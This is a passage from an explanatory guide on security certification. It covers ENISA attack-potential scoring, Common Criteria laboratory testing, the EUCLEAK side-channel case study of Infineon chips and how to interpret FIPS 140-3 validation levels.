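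The score drops most when the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share. In that case, ENISA's general rule is to give no points for exploitation, since the script can contain the key. The attack on the payment card would then score 20, which is Basic, and the card would fail AVA_VAN.3.

The general table would give the original attack 7 points for seven weeks, 8 for multiple experts, 7 for sensitive knowledge and 4 for specialised equipment. The total is 26 if the attackers can buy cards freely, or 36 if the evaluators decide that a month or more of access makes the opportunity "difficult". The card would pass either way because both totals are Beyond High, but the decision about access adds 10 points, as much as the gap between Enhanced-Basic and High.

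The assumption that the first team hands over a complete script is deliberately pessimistic. ENISA notes that criminals who attack cards for profit may not want to share their methods with rivals. The second group then has to repeat some of the research, so the real effort is higher than the score.

### Where the points stop rising

The highest level of expertise on the scale is "multiple experts", which ENISA defines as expertise in two or more different domains. An attack that needs two specialists scores the same 7 and 6 points as one that needs two thousand, however many fields they cover. The top row for time, "over four months", includes both five months and two years. Laboratories may use it only as an exception, when measurements let them extrapolate how long the attack would take. The highest level for equipment is two or more kinds of bespoke machine, whether they cost half a million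 euros or half a billion. The last step for samples comes at a hundred.

An attack that takes a hardware specialist and a cryptographer five months, with two machines costing 250,000 euros each, would score 20 points in identification: 6 for time, 7 for expertise and 7 for equipment. An attack that takes an intelligence agency two years, with two thousand specialists and a purpose-built laboratory, would get the same scores.

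The High band also has no upper limit. It starts at 31, and the top rows of the smartcard table add up to 76, with 41 for identification and 35 for exploitation. A real attack would rarely come close to that total, because information needed for identification does not count again in exploitation. An attack can score up to 6 more points if the chip's package is part of the certified product and hard to remove, and more again if the laboratory uses two kinds of special test sample. Whatever the exact maximum, the High band covers more than half of the scale. So does Beyond High in the general table, which runs from 25 to a maximum of 57.

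The tables were built to help a laboratory decide whether the easiest successful attack is above or below a threshold. No threshold lies above 31, so the tables don't need to distinguish between scores beyond that. The difference does matter to a buyer who fears a very large organisation, because a rating of high resistance means that the known attacks need at least a certain effort, but not whether they need a little more or a thousand times more.

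The sum also treats the factors as separate, although the CEM acknowledges that attackers can often substitute one for another, using money or skill to save time. A former employee who remembers the design needs no effort to obtain that knowledge. The score best fits an outsider who starts with nothing and takes the easiest route, and it needs adjusting for anyone who already has part of what the attack requires.

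### When a rule overrides the sum

Some cells in the smartcard table contain an asterisk instead of a number. The asterisk stands for "not practical", meaning that an attacker could not complete the attack in a useful way. A single asterisk gives the attack a High rating, whatever its other points.

How long an attack can take and still be useful depends on how people use the card. ENISA gives the example of a card that holds only its own keys, which the issuer deactivates within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is not practical against such a card, because the keys will no longer work by the time the thief extracts them. If the card holds keys for the whole system, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time before an issuer replaces a generation of cards. That figure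 suits payment fraud, but a spy who wants to read old messages might be willing to wait longer, so this part of the score also depends on what kind of attacker the evaluators have in mind.

For samples there is a formula. If the manufacturer expects to make *n* units, the number of samples becomes impractical at

identification: the smaller of 2,000 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²)

exploitation: the smaller of 500 and *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³)

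with logarithms to base 10 and the results rounded down. For 20,000 cards the limits are 1,025 and 248. For a million cards the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 apply. For a special run of 1,000 cards, the limits fall to 100 and 35. The idea is that nobody can quietly collect a large share of a small production run, which is reasonable for cards spread among many holders but less so if the whole run sits in one warehouse.

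An attack that uses bespoke equipment should lead to a rating of at least Moderate. Suppose one expert can develop an attack in a day and another can repeat it in a day, using public information and a few cards. A 210,000-euro machine counts as bespoke, so the attack scores 4 points for time, 9 for expertise and 11 for equipment. The total of 24 would otherwise give Enhanced-Basic, but the rule raises it to Moderate. A 190,000-euro machine counts only as specialised and scores 7, so the total is 20, or Basic. The 20,000-euro difference in price therefore changes the card's resistance rating by two levels. Laboratories can soften this effect by reclassifying a machine that attackers could rent, but the classification then depends on judgement rather than a fixed price limit.

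### Why an attack loses points with age

The first person to develop a new type of attack may spend months on it and build new equipment, but the next person who applies it to a different card has much less to do. ENISA lets the laboratory count the original development time, and the expertise where relevant, until a cut-off date. The certification body decides this date, and the European scheme then harmonises it. After that date, developing the technique no longer earns points, but adapting it to a particular card still does.

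Suppose most of the five weeks in the laser attack example went into inventing the technique. Once the technique is established, a proficient person might adapt it to the same card within a week. Time in identification then falls from 5 points to 2 and expertise from 7 to 2, so the total drops from 36 to 28. The unchanged card now resists only Moderate attackers. Two identical cards can get different results if one is examined before the technique is established and the other after, which is one more reason to check when a certificate was issued.

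A laboratory team that has run the same attack on twenty similar products can repeat it quickly, but ENISA wants the score to reflect how difficult the attack is for people outside the laboratory. The evaluators therefore have to estimate how long it would take someone without their practice or notes, and that estimate is hard to check.

Under the 2025 regulation, a certified product that has not changed may still need a reassessment if the threat environment changes. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope. The old level stays on the certificate until somebody starts a reassessment.

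### Who settles a disputed score

Developers want high scores, because an attack that needs more effort does less harm to their claim. The laboratory must explain each value in its evaluation report, and the developer can challenge the calculation before certification. The laboratory, the developer and the certification body then discuss it. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides.

Evaluators often stop before an attack is complete and estimate the remaining time from what they have measured. If the developer disputes a well-founded estimate, the laboratory has to run extra tests and tell the certification body. It may not take the time for these from tests already planned for other attacks. Otherwise, a developer could use up the laboratory's time by arguing about one attack.

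This procedure probably catches obvious mistakes, since the developer knows the product better than anyone. It also means the buyer sees the outcome of a negotiation they took no part in. The three documents that come with a certificate do not include the evaluation report, which gives the reasons for each value.

A group called JHAS publishes and advises on the smartcard rating method. Eurosmart, the industry association that runs the group, says in *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* that it is industry-led and includes certification bodies, laboratories, developers and end users. Some of those who help to set the points also sell products that depend on them. This is hard to avoid, because few outsiders would know what a focused ion beam costs or how long a laser attack takes.

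Other expert groups assign different points. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers payment terminals and similar equipment, assigns 2 points instead of 5 for a single expert in identification. It measures time in working hours, with 180 hours to a month, and laboratories divide unattended machine time by three. A computer that runs unattended for three weeks (504 hours) therefore counts as 168 hours, just under a month.

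### Published attacks and the 2009 criticism

An attack that anyone can read about should take less effort than one that an attacker has to invent. At an international Common Criteria conference, Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued in *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* that the calculation did not take enough account of this. His main evidence was a sentence in the CEM under which evaluators' knowledge at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 need not extend to "specific conference proceedings or detailed theses produced by university research". He asked whether the assurance level can make any knowledge irrelevant, since attackers do not choose what to read based on a product's certificate.

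He contrasted the laboratory's limited resources with those of experts in the real world, which he called unlimited. That exaggerates the resources of any single attacker, but it fairly describes those of all potential attackers together. He thought the mismatch was worst for products in public use, which attackers can access freely and study at leisure. A laboratory should do better with products in restricted surroundings, where access and inside knowledge are harder for attackers to get. He wanted evaluators to keep up with the public domain and scores to match "the attacks in the street".

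The sentence he objected to is still in the 2022 edition. But from AVA_VAN.3 upwards, evaluators are expected under the same passage to search conference papers and theses, so his complaint now applies only to the two lowest steps. The exclusion can be defended there on practical grounds, because a cheap evaluation cannot include a full search of the research literature. That defence is weaker when a paper comes with a working program. According to the CEM, freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out an attack, and a Basic attacker can download such a tool as easily as anyone else.

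The smartcard rules treat a newly published attack as expert work if the attacker has to build it from a paper or a patent, and as proficient work once usable procedures are available. The points for developing the attack also lapse, so its score falls as it spreads from a research group to ordinary criminals. The remaining weakness is the delay, since points lapse only when a certification body sets a date, and attackers can use a published method the day it appears.

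Software attacks are still hard to rate. ENISA's document on security boxes leaves advice on rating such attacks to a later revision. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry association for secure devices, lists how to rate successful software attacks meaningfully among the questions for a working group. The group also wants a method for weaknesses that evaluators have found but cannot demonstrate.

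## How laboratories test up to the limit, and what they leave out

Evaluators can score only the attacks they know about, and the laboratory has a few months and a fixed budget to find attacks.

### From a search to a verdict

Evaluators begin by searching public sources for weaknesses in the product and in similar ones. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security tells its laboratories to search vulnerability databases for every component they can identify, including those from other companies, and to report the search terms, the databases and their reasons for dismissing results. The evaluators then investigate each remaining result by analysis or by trying the attack. The developer may explain why a weakness doesn't apply, but the evaluators have to check that the explanation is reasonable.

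Swedish evaluators should also search for weaknesses outside the TOE if the customer receives other components that are hard to replace, or if the TOE needs one specific version of another product.

To find unreported weaknesses, evaluators study the design documents and write down hypotheses, which the Common Criteria call *potential vulnerabilities*. For example, a chip might take slightly longer to process some keys than others, or a brief drop in voltage might make it skip a PIN check. For smartcards, ENISA publishes a catalogue of attack methods, from cutting wires inside the chip to breaking the barriers between applications. The laboratory has to consider every example in the catalogue, but only has to carry out those it and the certification body agree are relevant. It usually needs to add tests of its own.

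The evaluators then attack the product in its certified configuration. If an attack within the claimed attack potential works, the product fails unless the developer repairs it and the laboratory tests it again. A vulnerability that only an attack above the claimed potential can exploit is classed as residual. If an attack doesn't work, the evaluators drop the hypothesis that the product is vulnerable to it.

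### Three months of testing

For a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, ENISA expects testing to take about three person-months, not counting the analysis beforehand. It expects one to three person-months for a *composite* product, such as a payment application on an already certified chip, because the laboratory relies on the chip's earlier results. Laboratories may depart from these figures if they explain why to the certification body.

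Three person-months is not much compared with what a patient attacker can spend. Evaluators have design documents, source code and the developer's help, which should save them a lot of work. But evaluations can stall and overrun their budgets on problems that better preparation would have prevented, according to *SoK* (2026), a review by an evaluator at an American-accredited laboratory.

An evaluator is unlikely to work on attacking a product for more than three months, but AVA_VAN.5 also covers some attacks that take longer. Evaluators estimate the length of these attacks by extrapolating from partial results. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory recovers 16 bits of a 128-bit key in six days and finds that each further 16 bits would take as long, so measuring the whole key would take 48 days. An attacker would stop measuring after 96 bits, because a computer can try the remaining 4.3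 billion combinations, so the estimate is 36 days.

If the second attacker has to repeat all the measurements, a 36-day attack earns seven more points for time than a six-day attack. That difference is larger than the width of the Moderate band for smartcards, so the time estimate can change the verdict. ENISA does not accept an estimate based on intuition or a lucky success for the top time rating.

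Laboratories can also save time with special samples. On an *open sample*, the evaluator can load test software or bypass some protections. The evaluator can then scan the chip for laser-sensitive spots without it shutting itself down, and attack the normal product at those spots. On a *sample with known secrets*, the evaluator knows the key in advance and can check whether the attack is working after recovering a few bits.

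Criminals may not have such samples, so the evaluators score the attack twice, first for an attacker without the samples and then as the laboratory carried it out, with extra points for how hard the samples would be to obtain. The lower score normally counts. However, an attack that would be impractical without the samples stays "not practical" if the samples are not public and the developer formally declares that users cannot reach the function in question.

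An attacker may also be able to buy a substitute for the open sample. ENISA uses the term *sibling product* for a product already on sale that shares features with the TOE but has fewer protections or more functions. If a sibling product is as useful to the attacker as the open sample, the laboratory has to reduce the extra points.

### Weaknesses above the limit

According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, laboratories need to report residual vulnerabilities only from the category just above the claimed attack potential, because the procedure tends to disregard attacks two or more categories above it. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, which covers Basic attackers, they need to report weaknesses that require Enhanced-Basic potential but not those that require Moderate.

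Leaving out attacks above the limit keeps the work manageable, but attacks score fewer points as they age, and the evaluation may contain no record of one that later comes within the limit.

Buyers do not receive the evaluation report, which lists the residual vulnerabilities. The laboratories' steps, tools and results are also often confidential (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023, *sec-certs*), so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of known weaknesses would help attackers. But a buyer who fears an attacker slightly stronger than the certificate covers cannot tell whether the laboratory found ten attacks just above the limit or none.

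### How a certificate ages

Swedish evaluators should repeat their database search if 30 days or more pass before the certification body finalises its comments on their report. After that, the product may be on sale for years. An EUCC certificate normally lasts up to five years, or longer if the national authority approves.

Unless the certificate includes a procedure for patches, a customer who installs an urgent one may no longer be running the certified product, while a customer who doesn't install it keeps the flaw. Under the Common Criteria, developers can add small changes through a *maintenance update* without a full new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products in which a vulnerability had been disclosed since certification. One developer left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Another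 fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. Several developers argued that the vulnerabilities were outside the target of evaluation, but gave their reasons only in an unpublished analysis.

A failed reassessment can end an EUCC certificate early, but vulnerabilities seem to have rarely ended older Common Criteria certificates early. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 older certificates that were valid for less than a year, and could link only two to a publicly recorded vulnerability. They conclude that developers mostly end certificates early for other reasons. The public records do not say why a certificate ended, so a buyer cannot tell whether the product was broken or its maker had stopped selling it.

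### EUCLEAK: a flaw that evaluators missed for 14 years

In September 2024, the French security company NinjaLab published an attack on security chips from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug into a computer or phone to prove their identity to websites. The attacker extracts a secret key from the chip and can then make a copy of the device that works for one of the owner's accounts.

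The chip was certified at about the highest level available. The version in the YubiKey was certified at EAL6+ in 2018. Roche counts about 80 evaluations of Infineon chips with the vulnerable software between 2010 and 2024, and nearly 30 maintenance updates. Laboratories evaluated the TPMs, which protect a computer's start-up, at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5.

The flaw is in a calculation that the chip performs whenever it signs a message. In the signature method, ECDSA, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and combines it with its permanent private key *d*:

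s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here *h* is a digest of the message, *r* and *s* are the signature, and *N* is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

Infineon's software calculated k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. Roche could read that timing from the weak electromagnetic signals the chip gives off as it works. Infineon had disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was too small to hide *k*.

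The YubiKey does not reveal its keys or let users choose them, which makes it hard to study. Roche therefore bought a Feitian A22, a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, on which he could set the keys himself. He worked out the algorithm on the card and then moved the attack to the YubiKey.

The research took two years, with long pauses, including one from the summer of 2023 to early 2024, when Roche had given it up. Repeating the attack is much quicker. The attacker needs to open the case, record signals for a few minutes and run a calculation that took Roche about a day. He thinks better software could reduce this to under an hour. The basic equipment cost about 10,000 euros, including the computer. Roche also used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about 30,000 euros, but he is confident the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker may also need the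 victim's password, and has to return the device before the owner misses it. Roche did not study how to reseal the case.

The following score is an estimate from Roche's figures and the smartcard table, not an official rating.

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over four months | 6 | Under a day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
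| Knowledge | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Under 10 | 0 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Special test samples | Restricted | 2 | – | – |
| Total | | 16 | | 9 |

The last two points are for the Feitian card, a related product that anyone could buy but nobody had publicly identified as a substitute. The total is 25, so a chip vulnerable to this attack resists attackers only up to the Moderate level, while AVA_VAN.5 requires a total of at least 31.

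Some of these choices are debatable. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) calls the work "particularly crafty" when describing a request to reproduce it, which may justify rating the second attacker as an expert too. If the laboratory also counted several experts in the research and allowed the second attacker more than a day, the total would be 30, still one point short. Counting Roche's analysis software as bespoke equipment would raise it to 32, but ENISA allows that only if the software isn't also scored under time and expertise, as it is in this estimate. A laboratory that accepted the 10,000-euro equipment as standard would get 21, or Enhanced-Basic.

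For the chips at AVA_VAN.5, the certificate probably covered an attacker strong enough to carry out this attack, and the laboratories missed an attack within the limit. The case is less clear for the TPMs. A score of 25 would be enough to pass AVA_VAN.4, so the limit itself may have been too low. Roche found the same kind of leak in an Infineon TPM but did not carry out the full attack on it.

The laboratories can be partly excused, because Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the extended Euclidean algorithm, and researchers had described the algorithm in 2020 as generally considered safe. But the evaluators could read the source code, while Roche spent much of his time reconstructing it from signals. He noticed the uneven timing in his early recordings, before he knew which algorithm the chip used.

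The eighty evaluations are also weaker evidence than eighty independent ones would be, because many covered new versions of the same chips with much the same software. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually carries out a product's later evaluations. If the first team assumed the calculation was safe, later teams may well have relied on its work.

In April 2024, Roche contacted the companies and the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, which also run their countries' certification schemes. Yubico acknowledged within a week that the whole YubiKey 5 series was affected. It was already replacing Infineon's software with its own, and released the new firmware, version 5.7, in May. GCVE's vulnerability record, *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), also lists Yubico's YubiHSM 2 devices with firmware before 2.4.0. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so the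 older keys remain vulnerable.

By late July, Infineon had a working repair that used a larger random number to disguise *k*. The company neither confirmed nor denied that all its security chips were affected. It offered NinjaLab a repaired chip to test, but Roche declined because he could not check the repair properly without the source code. He left that check to the evaluation laboratories. As far as he knew, the repaired software had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation when he published. ANSSI and BSI each met NinjaLab to discuss technical details. Roche's timeline, which ends on 3 September 2024, mentions no change to a certificate.

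Roche still advises people to keep using their keys. The main danger for most users is a fake website that steals passwords, and a vulnerable YubiKey still protects against that.

### What happens to certified products in general

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic has tried to measure how often certified products turn out to be vulnerable. Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and wrote software to match the product names to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. In a manual check of 100 certificates, 89% of the matches were correct.

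At least one recorded vulnerability matched 362 certificates (88 active and 274 archived), about 7% of the total. But the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the vulnerability database, and more than half of those had a vulnerability. Neither figure is a good estimate of the true rate, because the database omits many flaws and probably covers widely used products better than obscure ones.

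About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were public beforehand, but some of these may not have affected the TOE. The developer may have repaired the flaw, or it may have been in another part of the product. The public documents often do not show whether either was the case.

The researchers also tested whether products evaluated at higher levels had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. These products tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but hardly fewer of them. The researchers used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that higher levels go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. For the AVA_VAN step, the correlation was −0.08 with the number of vulnerabilities and −0.34 with their average severity. For the EAL, the correlations were −0.02 (not statistically significant) and −0.28.

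This may be because better testing catches the worst flaws, or because different kinds of products seek different levels. A small device with few functions may have milder flaws whether or not anyone evaluates it. The correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study's results also don't show whether certified products resisted the attacks their certificates covered. The database rates a flaw's severity, not the attack potential needed to exploit it, so a severe flaw may require a stronger attacker than the certificate covers. The matching also ignores the boundaries of the TOE. In one evaluation of a network camera, the laboratory assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. The study would count an attack over that network as a vulnerability, although the certificate never covered it.

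The study is least informative about the strongest claims, those at AVA_VAN.5. The main products at that level are smartcards and similar chips, but the smartcard industry does not report flaws mainly through the public database. The researchers found only two distinct smartcard vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates, and left the category out of the correlations.

One of the two was ROCA, a 2017 flaw in Infineon's software that let attackers work out private keys. The sec-certs software linked it directly to 16 certificates and found 119 more that referred to those 16. These references matter because a certified card often contains a certified chip. In *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) identified about a dozen components on which at least 10% of all certified products rely. A missed attack on one of these components can undermine hundreds of certificates.

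Estonia's experience with ROCA shows how hard it can be for a buyer to learn that a certified product is vulnerable. In June 2017, EU governments received a warning that named two affected products but not the manufacturer of their chip. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government learned only in early September that its identity cards were vulnerable, shortly before elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. The researchers later followed the references from the two named products and found more than a hundred related certificates, but not the one for the Estonian card. That card used a different certified chip with the same software, and finding its certificate required an expert who knew to search for the software version.

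## Reading a FIPS 140 security level

Unlike an AVA_VAN level, a FIPS 140 level does not specify an attack potential, so the reader has to infer from the required protections which attackers a product would stop.

### Modules, laboratories and editions

FIPS 140 applies to *cryptographic modules*. ISO/IEC defines a module as a set of hardware and either software or firmware that implements security functions within an explicit *cryptographic boundary*. A module may be a program library, a chip, or a hardware security module (HSM), a protected computer that holds keys for an organisation such as a bank. Like a target of evaluation, the module can be a small part of what the customer buys.

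The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). A vendor has an accredited laboratory test its module. The laboratory sends the results to the CMVP, which reviews them, resolves any comments with the laboratory and adds the module to a public database. Federal agencies in both countries accept validated modules for protecting sensitive information, which in the United States excludes classified information.

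The current standard, FIPS 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It is only a few pages long because it takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759. NIST's SP 800-140 changes some of those tests, and SP 800-140A to SP 800-140F change or replace the annexes of ISO/IEC 19790, for instance with NIST's own list of approved algorithms.

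ISO/IEC published a new edition of 19790 in February 2025, but the programme applies the 2012 edition, with corrections from 2015, and the 2017 edition of 24759. One sentence in FIPS 140-3 calls for the "latest edition" of both, but *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), the text of SP 800-140, names the older editions, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* still listed them in November 2025. A FIPS validation therefore does not confirm a vendor's claim to meet the 2025 edition.

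### What each level requires

The requirements cover eleven areas, and a module gets a level from 1 to 4 in each area that applies to it. Its overall level is the lowest of these. A Level 4 module protects its keys better than a Level 1 module, but its encryption is no stronger, because the cryptographic techniques are the same at all four levels.

The table shows the requirements that reveal most about the attacker. A *non-invasive* attack reads secrets from a module's timing, power use or electromagnetic signals without breaking into it.

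| Level | Physical protection | Authentication of operators | Abnormal temperature or voltage | Non-invasive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None required | No requirement | No test metrics |
| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering | By role | No requirement | No test metrics |
| 3 | Strong or hard enclosure | By individual identity | Automatic protection or a laboratory test | International metrics exist |
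| 4 | Erasure of keys after any breach | By identity, with two factors | Automatic protection | International metrics exist |

A Level 1 certificate does not cover physical attackers. A software library cannot protect its keys from someone who controls the computer's operating system. It may stop an attacker who sees only encrypted data and hopes the vendor has made a mistake in an algorithm.

According to WinMagic (2026), a disk-encryption company, Level 2 requires tamper evidence and role-based authentication. A tamper-evident seal can reveal tampering but doesn't prevent it. It works only against an attacker who needs the owner to keep using the device, such as a repair technician who copies a key and hands the device back, and only if the owner inspects the seal. Level 2 doesn't cover a thief who doesn't mind visible damage. Where the module runs on a general operating system, Level 2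 also implies an attacker who is another user of the same computer. The tester sets up the system to protect the keys and then tries to read or change them without permission.

Level 3 implies an attacker who tries to drill, cut or prise into the module. Crypto4A (2026), which makes HSMs, describes the level as requiring strong protection against physical tampering and strict identity-based authentication. In Schaffer's tests, the laboratory checks the hardness of the enclosure, or of the resin around the circuits, at the lowest and highest temperatures the vendor intends for operation, storage and distribution. Without this check, an attacker might be able to crack the resin by freezing it.

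Some Level 3 modules accept a key in parts from different people. Each person must then log in separately, and reconstructing the key must require at least two parts. These rules imply that the attacker is a dishonest employee acting alone, since two who conspire could have the whole key.

Heat, cold and unusual voltages can make a circuit misbehave and leak secrets. The vendor of a Level 3 module can address this in two ways. The module can monitor its own temperature and voltage, and shut down or erase its keys when either leaves the normal range. Alternatively, the laboratory tests the module at extreme temperatures and voltages to check that it works normally, shuts down or erases its keys. Schaffer lists the testing option for Level 3 only, so a Level 4 module must use the monitoring option.

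According to *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, by the network-security company SecureW2, a Level 4 module must also erase its sensitive data immediately upon any attempted breach. The implied attacker has the module in a workshop and can attack it from every side with a drill, a freezer and an adjustable power supply. SecureW2 adds that almost all buyers are in defence, intelligence and high-value finance, which may be true but does not show that the module can resist an intelligence service.

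### Attackers in the standard's own text

FIPS 140-3 names its adversaries in a single passage, which states that the requirements are meant to help protect sensitive government or commercial data from people such as hackers, political activists and economic competitors. The main goal in designing a secure system is to "make the cost of any attack greater than the possible payoff".

This principle could have been the basis for a score like attack potential, but NIST does not attach a cost to any level. If a module protects transfers worth a million dollars, an attack on it should cost more than a million, but a buyer can't tell from "Level 3" whether it would cost ten thousand or ten million. The principle is also hard to apply to an attacker who isn't after money, because a government may value one diplomatic message far above any market price. NIST warns that conformance is "not sufficient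 to ensure that a particular module is secure" and leaves it to the operator to ensure that the owner of the information accepts the remaining risk.

The levels go back to FIPS 140-1, which a government and industry working group developed and NIST published in 1994. The group wanted to cover data of different sensitivity, from low-value administrative records to "life protecting data", and locations from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected one. Agencies were to choose a level based on what they were protecting and where they kept it.

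Around 1991, engineers at IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, the last being teams of specialists with ample money and equipment. The FIPS levels date from about the same time, but they match these classes poorly, and NIST's history of the levels doesn't mention IBM. Level 3 has a hard enclosure, which would mainly hinder outsiders, and split keys, which would mainly hinder insiders. No level is defined by the resources of a funded organisation. IBM's classes are a sensible checklist for a buyer, but they can't be used to interpret a FIPS certificate.

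Schaffer's tests do include some attempts at misuse. The tester tells the module to erase its keys and then tries to use them. The tester also tries to take on roles before anyone has initialised the module, when those roles should be closed. These steps are fixed in advance, and the tester does not score the skill or time an attack would need. The tests leave more room for judgement when the vendor explains why the enclosure is hard enough for the design, or why the module erases its keys too fast for anyone to compromise them. Both answers depend on how good the attacker's tools are, which the tests do not specify.

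FIPS 140 is also less demanding about known flaws than the Common Criteria, under which evaluators search the vulnerability databases themselves. The vendor lists the publicly recorded vulnerabilities associated with the module and explains why each one is irrelevant or how the vendor has mitigated it, and the tester checks these explanations. Schaffer doesn't add a requirement for an open-ended search for unknown weaknesses.

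The major change in FIPS 140-3 was the addition of requirements for non-invasive attacks, but their status is still unsettled. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17825 (ISO/IEC, 2024), gives test metrics for Levels 3 and 4. The CMVP can replace these with its own metrics, through *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020). NIST published a draft revision of that document in August 2021 and still listed it as a draft in November 2025. The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 includes ISO/IEC 17825 in its annex on metrics, but the CMVP has not been applying that edition. A Level 3 or Level 4 validation therefore does not by itself show that a laboratory tried a non-invasive attack on the module. Buyers can check the "non-invasive security" entry in the validation record. If it reads "N/A", the validation is no evidence either way about the module's resistance to such attacks.

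The last of the eleven areas, "mitigation of other attacks", leaves the choice of attack to the vendor. A vendor can use it to describe a built-in defence that the other areas do not require, or leave the area out if there is none. Level 4 is the only level at which a vendor claiming such a defence must also document how to test whether it works. Two modules at the same level can therefore differ a good deal in which attacks they resist.

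### Reading one validation

Certificate 5581 covers the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library that provides cryptography for programs written in the Go programming language. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a set of pages that NIST keeps updating, lists the validation as active under FIPS 140-3, with a "sunset date" of 12 November 2031.

The module's overall level is 1. Under "security level exceptions", the record lists "N/A" for physical security and non-invasive security, because the module is software and has no enclosure of its own. The other nine areas are not listed as exceptions, so they are also at Level 1. The record also lists the approved algorithms, including several forms of the AES cipher, each with a link to a separate algorithm validation.

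The first of two caveats limits the validation to the module "when operated in approved mode", the setting in which it provides its approved services. This can exclude a lot of real use. An unsigned 808bits article, *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), cites a sales engineer at an HSM manufacturer who claims that over 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs run them with FIPS mode off. One secondhand estimate is weak evidence for the number, but any customer who runs an HSM this way is not running the validated configuration.

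The second caveat means the certificate gives no assurance about the strength of keys that come from outside the module. If an application turns the word "password" into a key and loads it, the module will encrypt the data correctly, but an attacker will still guess the key.

The reader should then open the module's *security policy*, the public document that sets out the module's operating rules. It should explain how to run the module in approved mode. For hardware at the higher levels, it must also state the normal temperature and voltage range and what the module does outside that range. The security policy is the nearest equivalent to a security target, but it is not organised around a list of threats, so it may not describe an attacker.

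The operating environment is especially important for a library, which relies on the operating system to keep other programs out of its memory. Buyers should check that the laboratory tested the module on the system and processor they use. If the vendor only affirms that the module also works there, buyers are relying on the vendor's word.

A reader may infer from this record that an attacker who sees only data encrypted in approved mode under a strong key would have to defeat a tested implementation of approved algorithms. The record does not show that the module would resist someone who can touch the computer, control its operating system or measure its signals.

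### How long a validation lasts

A new validation stays on the active list for five years and then moves to the historical list, according to a 2020 version of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. The Go module's validation therefore probably dates from November 2026.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all validations still active under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to the historical list on 22 September 2026. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported the change that day. Agencies may still buy and use historical modules for existing systems, but not for new ones.

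These modules changed status because a standard had expired, not because they had suddenly become easier to attack. A validation can also end early. In December 2017, for example, NIST announced in its *Archived Notices* that it would move modules with an outdated method of encrypting keys to the historical list. A reader who finds a module on that list should therefore check why it is there.

New validations are slow. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Version 3.5 came out in April 2025 and was validated about 19 months later.

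A cloud provider may have to choose between a historical module and a newer one still awaiting validation. FedRAMP allows either if the provider tracks the choice as a risk. NIST's official view is stricter, since it regards data under unvalidated cryptography as "unprotected plaintext". That makes sense as a purchasing rule, because an agency cannot judge every vendor's code, but if an unvalidated module implements AES correctly, an attacker still has to break AES or steal the key.

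### The case for fixed requirements, and the case against

The best argument for prescribing mechanisms is that it makes testing consistent between laboratories, which NIST gives as an aim of the test methods in ISO/IEC 24759. It also helps buyers compare products, because two HSMs rated Level 3 for physical security have met the same physical requirements, whoever tested them.

Fixed tests should also be cheaper than open-ended research, though the public figures cover only NIST's fees and not the laboratory's charges. In October 2018, NIST's basic fee for reviewing a new module was 8,000 dollars at Level 1 and 10,000 dollars at each of the other levels. 808bits criticises how people use the certificates, but it credits the programme with driving out a generation of fraudulent cryptography and considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum.

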